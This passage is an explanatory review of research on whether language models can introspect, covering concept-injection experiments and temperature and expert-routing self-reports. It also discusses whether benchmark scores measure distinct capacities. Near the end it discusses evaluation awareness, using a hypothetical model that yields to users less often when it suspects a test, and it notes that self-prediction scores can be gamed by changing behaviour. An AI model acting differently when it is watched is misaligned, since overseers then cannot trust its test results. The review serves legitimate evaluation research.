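A model can predict its own behaviour from general or stored knowledge, without access to its current internal state. To test for that access, researchers need to know the state without relying on the model's report. They can set the state or record it while the model runs, then ask the model about it.

### Injecting a concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey set the state by adding a concept to a model's activations. He gave the model the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a word, and recorded its activations just before it replied. Subtracting its average activations for other words left a concept vector, a list of numbers that captures what is distinctive about that word. He then added the vector to the activations at one layer while the model answered a question about its own state:

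$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

Here h is the vector of original activations, v is the concept vector and α is the injection strength. Real vectors contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. If the activations are (2.0, 0.5, 1.0) for "bread" and average (1.5, 0.7, 0.2) for other words, the concept vector is the difference, (0.5, −0.2, 0.8). An injection at strength 2 adds (1.0, −0.4, 1.6) to h.

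The prompt explained that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into the model's network, then asked whether the model detected one and what it was about. The wording was the same with or without an injection, so the model could not find the answer in the prompt. Lindsey counts a report as introspective awareness only if it meets four criteria:

| Criterion | What the report must do | A report that fails |
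|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Describe the internal state correctly | The model claims knowledge it does not have |
| Grounding | Change if the state changes | The model says it is a transformer because its training taught it to |
| Internality | Depend on the state itself, not on text the model has already written | The model notices that it keeps writing about bread and infers an injection |
| Metacognitive representation | Come from an internal representation of the state, not just an impulse to say a word | The model begins "I am thinking about", and the injection makes "love" the next word |

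The last criterion is why Lindsey asks the model whether there is an injected thought at all. Injecting "bread" makes the model more likely to say "bread", but has no obvious connection with the word "yes". Lindsey accepts that a "yes" is only indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation, because he did not find the representation itself.

A reply counted as a success if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. The standard versions of the models produced no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. If the true false-alarm rate were 3%, the chance of seeing none in 100 trials would be about 5%.

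Injections worked best about two-thirds of the way through the network, at strengths of 2 and 4. The model usually failed to report weaker ones. With stronger ones, the concept could dominate the reply. For example, with "vegetables" injected, the model wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it. Some injections affected the reply even though the model didn't report them. With "ocean" injected, it wrote that it detected nothing, but added that the ocean remained calm.

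Of the nine standard models, all from 2025 or earlier, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, but the ranking of the others did not closely match their general ability. Models trained only to predict text often gave false positives, and none did better than chance. Some variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals did better than the standard versions, which suggests that a tendency to avoid discussing inner states had hidden part of the standard models' ability to report them.

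Lindsey also checked whether injections make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. He injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and affirmative replies did not increase. The model might also have claimed to detect a thought because doing so let it talk about the injected concept. When the prompt allowed it to discuss any concept if it detected nothing, Opus 4.1 still detected injections in 18% of 50 trials.

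### Self-modelling and introspection

Lindsey reserves "introspection" for access to one's own internal states. He prefers "self-modelling" for knowledge of how one would behave in a given situation, which Binder and colleagues tested.

The same distinction applies to knowing whether one knows something. Lindsey cites a case study of a model in which the mechanism for recognizing familiar people and things seemed to work separately from the one for retrieving facts about them. Such a model could correctly say that it does not know an answer, even if it had not inspected the process that would produce one.

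### Judging one's own temperature

Temperature is another setting that researchers know and a model might report. If a model gives one word a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2 at temperature 1, the probabilities become 0.94 and 0.06 at temperature 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at temperature 2. High temperatures therefore produce more surprising text, which any reader can use as a clue to the temperature.

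In 2025, Comşa and Shanahan argued that a model introspects in a minimal sense if an internal state causes it to report that state accurately. Their example was a model that wrote a sentence and then used it to judge whether its sampling temperature was high or low. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* objects that, by this definition, a patient who learns of a fever by reading a thermometer would also be introspecting. It proposes that introspection must give a system information about its internal states more reliably than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. If a model judged its temperature correctly 80% of the time, and other models did equally well from the same sentences, the sentences would be enough to explain its success.

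The researchers tested two GPT and two Gemini models at temperatures from 0 to 2, asking them for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (video game creatures). The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, regardless of the actual setting. In a second experiment, each model judged the temperature of its own sentences as it wrote them, and all four models then judged the finished sentences. Accuracy was no better than chance, and models judged their own sentences no more accurately than those of other models.

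The comparison was slightly unfair to self-reports. A model judging itself wrote its judgement at the temperature under test, which could be as high as 2, while the outside judges ran at 0. Temperature is an odd choice of internal state, because the software applies it after the network has calculated its probabilities. A model could still infer the setting by comparing the words it wrote with the probabilities it gave them, but these models do not seem to have done so. The result is much weaker evidence about whether models can report their activations.

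### Detecting a disturbance without identifying it

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection test on two large open-weight models with 821 concepts. Both models detected injections much more often than they identified them:

| Model | Highest detection rate at any layer | Highest correct identification rate at any layer | False alarms |
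|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

These rates leave out incoherent replies, which strong injections often caused, so they are not directly comparable with Lindsey's 20%.

When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple". If the models had partly recognised the injected concept, their mistakes should have been related to it. Lederman and Mahowald propose instead that a model detects that something is unusual, then guesses what it is. A guess is sometimes right because the injection also makes the model more likely to name the injected concept.

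Two further experiments support this explanation. When the researchers stopped the injection before the reply began, detection hardly changed, but at later layers the model mentioned the concept much less often. Wrong guesses also came earlier than correct ones, about 12 words into the reply compared with an average of 15 to 43, depending on the layer.

The detection rates partly reflect a bias towards answering "yes". At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Even at a layer where it distinguished the two, it claimed to feel as if it had hands in 29% of trials at one injection strength. It claimed to detect injections more often than that, so bias does not seem to explain the whole effect.

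Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, offer some evidence that models do recover the injected concept. They injected one of nine concepts into the earlier part of a conversation, and the concept recovered from the model carried up to 1.05 bits of information about which one they had injected, out of the log₂ 9 (about 3.17) bits needed for perfect identification. Lederman and Mahowald reply that this experiment does not clearly separate recognising a concept from just being more likely to say it.

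Singh and colleagues question whether detecting an injected concept is introspection. In Lindsey's trials, the model's state was unusual exactly when he had injected a concept, so a model could answer correctly by detecting anything unusual. Singh and colleagues added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open-weight models frequently mistook these for injections, even when instructed to distinguish the two.

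Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, reply that detecting an anomaly can itself be introspective access, as long as the report depends on the internal change and is not a direct translation of it into words. Singh and colleagues hold that introspection requires a representation about the model's own state. They point out that a program could reliably print "my activations were altered" whenever a number exceeded a threshold, without monitoring itself in any richer sense. Much of this dispute is about what counts as introspection, so higher detection rates alone will not settle it.

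### How models detect injections

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced Gemma3-27B's detection of injections to two groups of internal features. One group, the gates, promotes the answer "no" by default. Injections activate a much larger and more varied group, the evidence carriers, which suppress the gates. When the researchers reset the leading gates to their levels without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' levels from an injected run into a normal one made the model report injections in up to 25.1% of trials.

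This mechanism can trigger the same report for many different concepts, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's account. It is more sensitive to some concepts than others. Gemma detected "trees" 97% of the time but never detected "monuments". Naming the concept relied on largely separate mechanisms in later layers.

Training strongly affects detection. Macar and colleagues compared versions of OLMo-3.1-32B from successive stages of training. The model still could not distinguish injections from normal trials after it had learned to predict text, or after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. It could do so only after preference training, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In a controlled comparison, the detection rate was 14.4 percentage points above the false-alarm rate after preference training, but 13.5 points below it after fine-tuning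 on only the better answers. The researchers do not know why training on pairs makes this difference.

Models may also have abilities that the standard test misses. Removing Gemma's tendency to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, although false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found signs of detection inside a Qwen model that usually denied it. Adding a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised reported detection from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false alarms.

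In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) found that eight open-weight models, with 0.5 billion to 15 billion parameters, could not tell when he had altered their computation. Their reports had an AUROC of about 0.5007. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen altered run gets a higher detection score than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is chance. But probes on the same activations detected the change with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another. A model trained for this task was almost perfect. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) similarly finds that models do not report injected pain states.

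Zou and colleagues had more success with small models by asking where the injection was. They injected a concept at one of ten tokens, or nowhere, and had the model choose a position or "none". *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) explains that asking about location reduces the influence of general differences between altered and normal runs. For example, a tendency to say "yes" would not help a model choose among ten positions.

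| Model | Correct position after an injection | Correct "none" without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. But Zou and colleagues chose the layer and strength that worked best for each model and kept only the 300 concepts that model located most accurately, so the scores show what is possible under favourable conditions. Shuffling the digits that labelled the positions also affected the results, with LLaMA correctly answering "none" in only 13.3% of normal trials.

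### Reporting states that occur naturally

In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) asks models about states that arise whenever they run, which avoids the need for injections. In people, proprioception is the sense of the body's position and movement. Geiping uses the term for a model's ability to report internal facts that researchers can check, such as which "expert" processed a word. Some models contain many small networks called experts, and each layer sends every token to only a few of them. A typical question is which expert layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat". The software can record the answer, but the answer does not appear in the text. With 256 experts in a layer, a random guess would be right about 0.4% of the time.

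Geiping trained models to answer such questions, first with fixed templates and then in conversations. Training changes the routing, so he took each correct answer from the same run he used to update the model. Models learned to report their top-ranked experts and their most likely alternative words, and improved on several other questions, including how uncertain they were about the next word. They did not seem able to learn what share of the routing weight went to the top-ranked expert.

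These results show that training can produce accurate reports of natural states, but not that the models read those states directly. A model could learn which experts usually handle "cat" in a given context and infer the answer from the text. Geiping tried to discourage this by giving less weight in training to answers that a simple table of words and experts could predict, but a model could still infer the answer from the wider context.

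Near-ties are a better test because when two experts score almost equally, tiny rounding differences can change which one comes first, even though the text is identical. The trained model usually named one of the two experts but could only guess which came first, so it failed where the text gave no help. When Geiping changed the routing artificially, the models trained on conversations still did better than chance, except when a random expert replaced the top one. This is some evidence of direct access, but the exception again fits inference from context. Training a second model on the same questions about the first would help to show which explanation is right, as it did for Binder and colleagues.

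Training on planted states has a similar weakness. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) notes that trained reports may rely on signals that merely correlate with the state.

### Relevance to ordinary self-description

Unlike questions about a model's tendencies, injection gives researchers a known cause to check self-reports against. But models never encounter injections in normal use, and in most of these tests the prompt describes what to look for. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of affirmative replies from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested introspective awareness. Geiping's training had limited wider effects. The trained models claimed human attributes less often and did slightly better on some questions about themselves, but their honesty was broadly unchanged.

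Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to ordinary self-description. He asked a model for the first word that came to mind on reading a sentence, but inserted a random word, such as "bread", as its reply. He then asked whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident, but did so less often if he had injected "bread" into its activations while it read the sentence. Injecting a different word, or injecting "bread" only after the reply, did not have this effect. The model's answer about what it intended therefore seems to depend on its earlier activations.

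The model's answer was still false, because Lindsey had chosen the word. The model also made up reasons for having thought of it. So a report can depend on an internal state, as the grounding criterion requires, and still be wrong about why the model did something.

Researchers could apply the same method to a tendency such as giving in when users disagree. They would inject a vector that makes a model give in more often, then ask the model how often it expects to give in. If its forecast rose with the measured rate, the model might be detecting the change in itself. But the vector might only make it talk more about giving in, so researchers should also ask how often it expects AI agents in general to give in. If that forecast rose by the same amount, the model's answer about itself would not be evidence of introspection.

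## Whether the scores isolate distinct capacities

A model that rebuilds fallen towers, answers questions about Sally correctly and predicts its own replies may have three separate capacities. Or it may have one general ability that helps with every test, or do well on a particular kind of test, such as multiple-choice questions. To tell these explanations apart, researchers must give the same models several tests and compare the results.

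Existing results are mixed on whether the scores measure distinct capacities. Models ranked in roughly the same order on all four block-building tasks, which a single general ability could explain. But in Ackerman's game, in which players ask, tell or pass, the best models without a reasoning trace were roughly as good as people at tracking what other players knew, yet no better than chance at recognising their own ignorance. A single general ability would not produce such a wide gap unless the self-knowledge scenarios were harder.

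### Three capacities and two kinds of test

Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix gives the correlation between every pair of tests when researchers measure several traits by several methods. Suppose that researchers test a large group of models for all three capacities, once with a question and once by watching what the model does:

| Capacity | Question | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Goal persistence | Would you rebuild the tower if it fell? | The model rebuilds the tower or gives up |
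| Theory of mind | What does your teammate think is in the bag? | The model tells its teammate about a swap or passes |
| Self-knowledge | Will your answer be right? | The model answers or delegates the question |

This matrix uses invented correlations:

| | Persistence, question | Theory of mind, question | Self-knowledge, question | Persistence, action | Theory of mind, action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
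| Theory of mind, question | 0.30 | | | | |
| Self-knowledge, question | 0.25 | 0.35 | | | |
| Persistence, action | **0.60** | 0.15 | 0.10 | | |
| Theory of mind, action | 0.20 | **0.65** | 0.20 | 0.30 | |
| Self-knowledge, action | 0.10 | 0.15 | **0.55** | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The bold figures compare the two tests of the same capacity, and average 0.60. Tests of different capacities in the same format average 0.30, so format has some effect, but less than capacity does. This pattern would support three distinct capacities. The next table compares it with two other invented patterns:

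| Average correlation between | Distinct capacities | Effect of test format | One general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of the same capacity in different formats | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Tests of different capacities in the same format | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Tests of different capacities in different formats | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

If the scores mainly reflected test format, a model that did well on one kind of question would do well on the others, but its answers would hardly predict its actions. If the scores reflected one general ability, each test would predict every other test about equally well.

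Even high correlations throughout would not prove that the three capacities are the same, because they could all depend on something else, such as the size of the model. Researchers can estimate how closely two tests, x and y, would correlate among models of the same size, z:

$$r_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Suppose that theory-of-mind and self-knowledge scores correlate at 0.65, and that each correlates at 0.80 with model size. The partial correlation between the two scores, controlling for size, is (0.65 − 0.64)/0.36, or about 0.03, so size accounts for almost all of their overlap. If each score correlated at only 0.50 with size, the partial correlation would be 0.53, and most of the overlap would need another explanation.

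The matrix also requires many models. Lin warns against treating 1,000 replies from one model as if they came from 1,000 participants, since this makes the results look far more certain than they are. With 18 unrelated models, an observed correlation of 0.50 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.04 to 0.78, which is wide enough to fit any of the three patterns.

### The closest existing study

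No published study appears to measure all three capacities in the same models. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It tests 18 models on 15 functions, grouped into metacognition, self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness. The tests include complex false-belief questions, judgements about whether the model can solve a problem, and plans for rearranging coloured blocks. The block test measures planning, so the benchmark does not cover goal persistence, which is whether a model continues after a setback.

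Li and colleagues conclude that awareness is distinct from general ability. As evidence, they report that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B have almost the same rating on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on models' replies, but differ by 24.2 on the overall awareness score. This figure cannot be a difference in points, because the scores of all 18 models lie between 45.8 and 66.1, a range of 20.3 points.

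The standard deviations of the models' scores are more informative. They were 6.8 to 9.6 in the four groups and 6.5 overall. The overall figure would be between 7.5 and 8.9 if scores in the four groups were perfectly correlated, and about 4 if they were uncorrelated. The actual figure implies an average correlation of roughly 0.4 to 0.7 between the groups. The groups therefore seem to overlap considerably without measuring a single ability, although 18 models allow only a rough estimate and the tests also differ in format.

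Some of the differences may have little to do with awareness. In the self-image test, for example, a model answers each question (such as what its favourite ice cream flavour is) ten times. A model that says "vanilla" every time scores 1, while one that splits its answers equally between two flavours scores 0.5. A model can therefore score well by repeating itself, whether or not it has a self-model. Scores on this test fell as overall awareness scores rose, which is weak evidence that self-knowledge is a separate capacity.

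### Effects of format on other benchmarks

Two studies have used the matrix to examine personality tests for language models. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) compared two questionnaires and required correlations between scores for the same trait to exceed those between scores for different traits by an average of more than 0.40. Comparing two questionnaires could not show whether a model's answers matched its actions. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) added ratings of 2,500 responses to behavioural prompts and found that the models' self-reports did not match their rated behaviour. It relied mainly on human raters, because a language model acting as judge might share the biases of the models it rates.

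In the largest comparison, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by what their creators meant to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal of harmful requests, and checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked the models similarly. They left eight benchmarks out of the main analysis, either because most models did about equally well on them or because formatting problems had distorted the rankings.

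Scores on reasoning benchmarks correlated with scores on knowledge benchmarks about as strongly as scores within each group correlated with each other, so the two groups do not seem to measure separate abilities. Some benchmarks also measured something other than what their creators intended. In one question from a bias benchmark, John and Maria go to the gym together and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that there is not enough information to tell. A model could choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and accuracy on this benchmark correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks.

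Desai and colleagues tested whether pairs of benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal agreed more closely if they shared a concept or a format. When they grouped the benchmarks into three formats, the estimated effect was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they used only two groups, benchmarks that used another model as a judge and all the others, the estimated effect of format rose to 0.526, and sharing a concept no longer predicted closer agreement.

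The method can still detect a real distinction. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so their rankings on the two kinds of benchmark were strongly negatively correlated. We would expect this if the two kinds measured different failures.

All 56 benchmarks were single exchanges in text, and none was designed to measure agency, false-belief reasoning or self-knowledge. The format effect therefore covers only different ways of answering, and asking a model to act could have a larger effect. Slater and colleagues' persuasion tasks suggest that it might, since some models were much better at answering questions about beliefs than at creating beliefs.

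### How researchers define what they measure

Tests can overlap because their creators have not settled what they are trying to measure. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks. They started with 46,114 conference papers, filtered them by keyword, screened the rest with GPT-4o mini, and had 29 experts make the final selection. The experts then answered 21 questions about each paper's intended target of measurement, tasks, scoring and claims. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers, and their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the review's percentages are approximate.

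Of the papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the papers had a widely accepted definition. About a third (35.2%) compared their results with other benchmarks that measure similar things.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. The right-hand column applies each of them to the scores for agency, theory of mind and self-knowledge:

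| Recommendation | Example |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Specify whether theory of mind includes working out what a character can see |
| Measure only that phenomenon | Check that an agent can stack blocks before scoring its persistence |
| Use representative tasks | Test persistence in coding and navigation as well as in block-building |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Compare results on old and new false-belief stories |
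| Prepare for contamination | Keep some stories private |
| Compare models statistically | Give confidence intervals for differences between models |
| Analyse errors | Check whether a bad self-prediction came from misreading the question |
| Justify construct validity | Explain why rebuilding a tower is evidence of agency |

### Separating capability from model size

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, estimates capabilities from patterns in test scores. The method uses a latent-variable model, in which a few unobserved capabilities explain the scores on many tests:

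$$x_i=\sum_k\lambda_{ik}f_k+e_i,\qquad f_k=w_k\ln n+u_k$$

- x is the score on test i, and f is the level of capability k.
- λ is the loading, or how strongly the test depends on that capability.
- e is item error, meaning anything that affects only this test, such as confusing wording.
- n is the number of parameters in the model, and w is how strongly the capability depends on it.
- u is the part of the capability that size does not explain.

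A theory-of-mind test should load strongly on the same capability as other theory-of-mind tests and weakly on other capabilities. Kearns compared this approach with two alternatives. Ordinary factor analysis accounts for item error but not model size. A method based on scaling laws, which describe how performance improves with size, leaves out item error, so it can count a quirk of one test as part of a capability.

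The data covered 4,395 models and 19 sets of multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language tasks. The sets included counting objects, detecting sarcasm and tracking objects as people swap them, but none appears to test goal persistence, theory of mind or self-knowledge. The models were also not all independent of one another. When other researchers removed redundant models from an earlier version of the same leaderboard, they kept 591 of 3,862.

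The average correlation between the tests was 0.64, and 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of model size. Ordinary factor analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the factors explained. In Kearns's new statistical model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was mostly a proxy for size.

That conclusion is too strong, because the new model also rescaled the scores. On a question with two options, an improvement from 90% to 95% now counts twice as much as one from 70% to 75%. With this rescaling but without size, the three factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, so rescaling seems to explain why the dominant factor disappeared. Size also accounted for only about 47% of the variation in that factor, so any general ability the language models share probably depends on more than their number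 of parameters.

Kearns also tested how well each method predicted scores on questions left out of the original analysis. The new model had an average squared error of 1.156, compared with 1.473 for the scaling-law method and 3.561 for a prediction from size alone. It did better than the scaling-law method on 12 of the 19 sets, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). Adding size improved two measures that balance accuracy against complexity, but made other measures of fit slightly worse. The study is therefore more useful for its method of investigating the three capacities than as evidence of how many capabilities language models have.

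### Using human tests on models

A test that isolates one capacity in people may measure something else in a model. A test has measurement equivalence if the same score means the same thing in both groups. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, compare the problem to one in cross-cultural psychology, where a questionnaire from one culture may not measure the same trait in another.

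Researchers can check individual questions by comparing people and models that have the same total score. If a question about a transparent box is much harder for the models than for those people, it probably draws on something different in the two groups. Psychologists call this differential item functioning. The perception questions in Tong and colleagues' benchmark are worth checking for it, since models did worse than chance on them but well elsewhere.

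Some evidence already suggests that personality tests do not measure the same things in models as in people. Lin reports that models sometimes agree with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert". Ye and colleagues describe several studies in which models' answers did not form the groups of traits that psychologists find in people. Similar scores can also come from different processes. In one study that Ye and colleagues review, OpenAI's o3 matched human accuracy on abstract reasoning problems but often relied on shortcuts the designers had not intended.

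Problems like these are a reason to design tests specifically for AI systems. Such tests can use methods that would be impossible with people, such as injecting a concept into a model's activations, and can cover facts that apply only to AI. For example, one question in *AwarenessBench* is whether the model could better persuade someone by writing thoughtful replies or by relying on its beauty.

The disadvantage is losing the comparison with people, as *AwarenessBench* illustrates. Li and colleagues gave 153 questions to 36 engineers, PhD students and high-school students, but left out two of the four self-awareness tests because they did not make sense for people. On a third, recognising one's own writing, they set the human score at 100% after a pilot test, which left only one self-awareness test on which human scores could vary. The lowest-scoring human group still scored 50.6% above the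 median model on self-awareness, but that lead depends partly on the fixed score.

Human results also help researchers find bad questions. Without them, we might not have known that people, like models, struggle with stories about transparent containers. Researchers could give people and models a shared set of questions, check that the questions are equivalent for both, and report scores on AI-only tests separately.

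### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises a test and behaves differently because of it. *AwarenessBench* measures only the recognition, for example by asking models whether their answer is likely to be used to evaluate their capabilities. Li and colleagues report that this is the only function on which the median model did better than people, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that the median model also did better on social awareness as a whole.

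Researchers could test whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour by giving it the same task with and without signs that it is a test. Suppose a model gives in to 10% of users who dispute its answers when it thinks it is being tested, and 40% otherwise. If it recognises 60% of the tests, the measured rate will be 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 40%, or 22%. Its rate in ordinary use will be 40%, assuming it never mistakes ordinary use for a test. If the model predicted 22%, it would get a perfect self-prediction score but underestimate its rate with real users by 18 percentage points.

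Recognising a familiar test can also lower a score, as when Claude mistook de Haan and colleagues' altered story for a classic false-belief task. If models changed their behaviour only on obvious tests, those tests would agree with each other more than with disguised tests of the same capacities. In a multitrait-multimethod matrix, this could look like an effect of format.

### When developers aim for a higher score

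Developers can also make a score less meaningful by trying to improve it. According to Bean and colleagues, this can happen even if nobody trains a model on the test questions. Developers keep the methods that raise the score and abandon the others, so over time the methods suit the benchmark better than the ability it is meant to measure. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, models did significantly worse when the questions were replaced with new ones of the same kind. Bean and colleagues think the likely cause is contamination, where test questions appear in the training data, but selecting methods to suit the benchmark could produce the same drop.

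Selective publication can have a similar effect. Kearns describes a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues, which found that companies had distorted Chatbot Arena rankings by reporting only some of their models' results. Neither example involves the three capacities, but the same checks would apply to them. If a model did much better than its predecessor on published false-belief questions, but no better on newly written ones or on tasks where it had to act on what others believed, its theory of mind would probably not have improved.

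Self-prediction scores need a different check, because developers can raise them by changing a model's behaviour instead of improving its predictions. For example, a model that never gives in to users only has to predict that it gives in 0% of the time. To detect this, researchers would have to measure the model's behaviour before and after training, as Blandfort and Pawar did, and test whether the model still predicts its behaviour well in situations where that behaviour varies.
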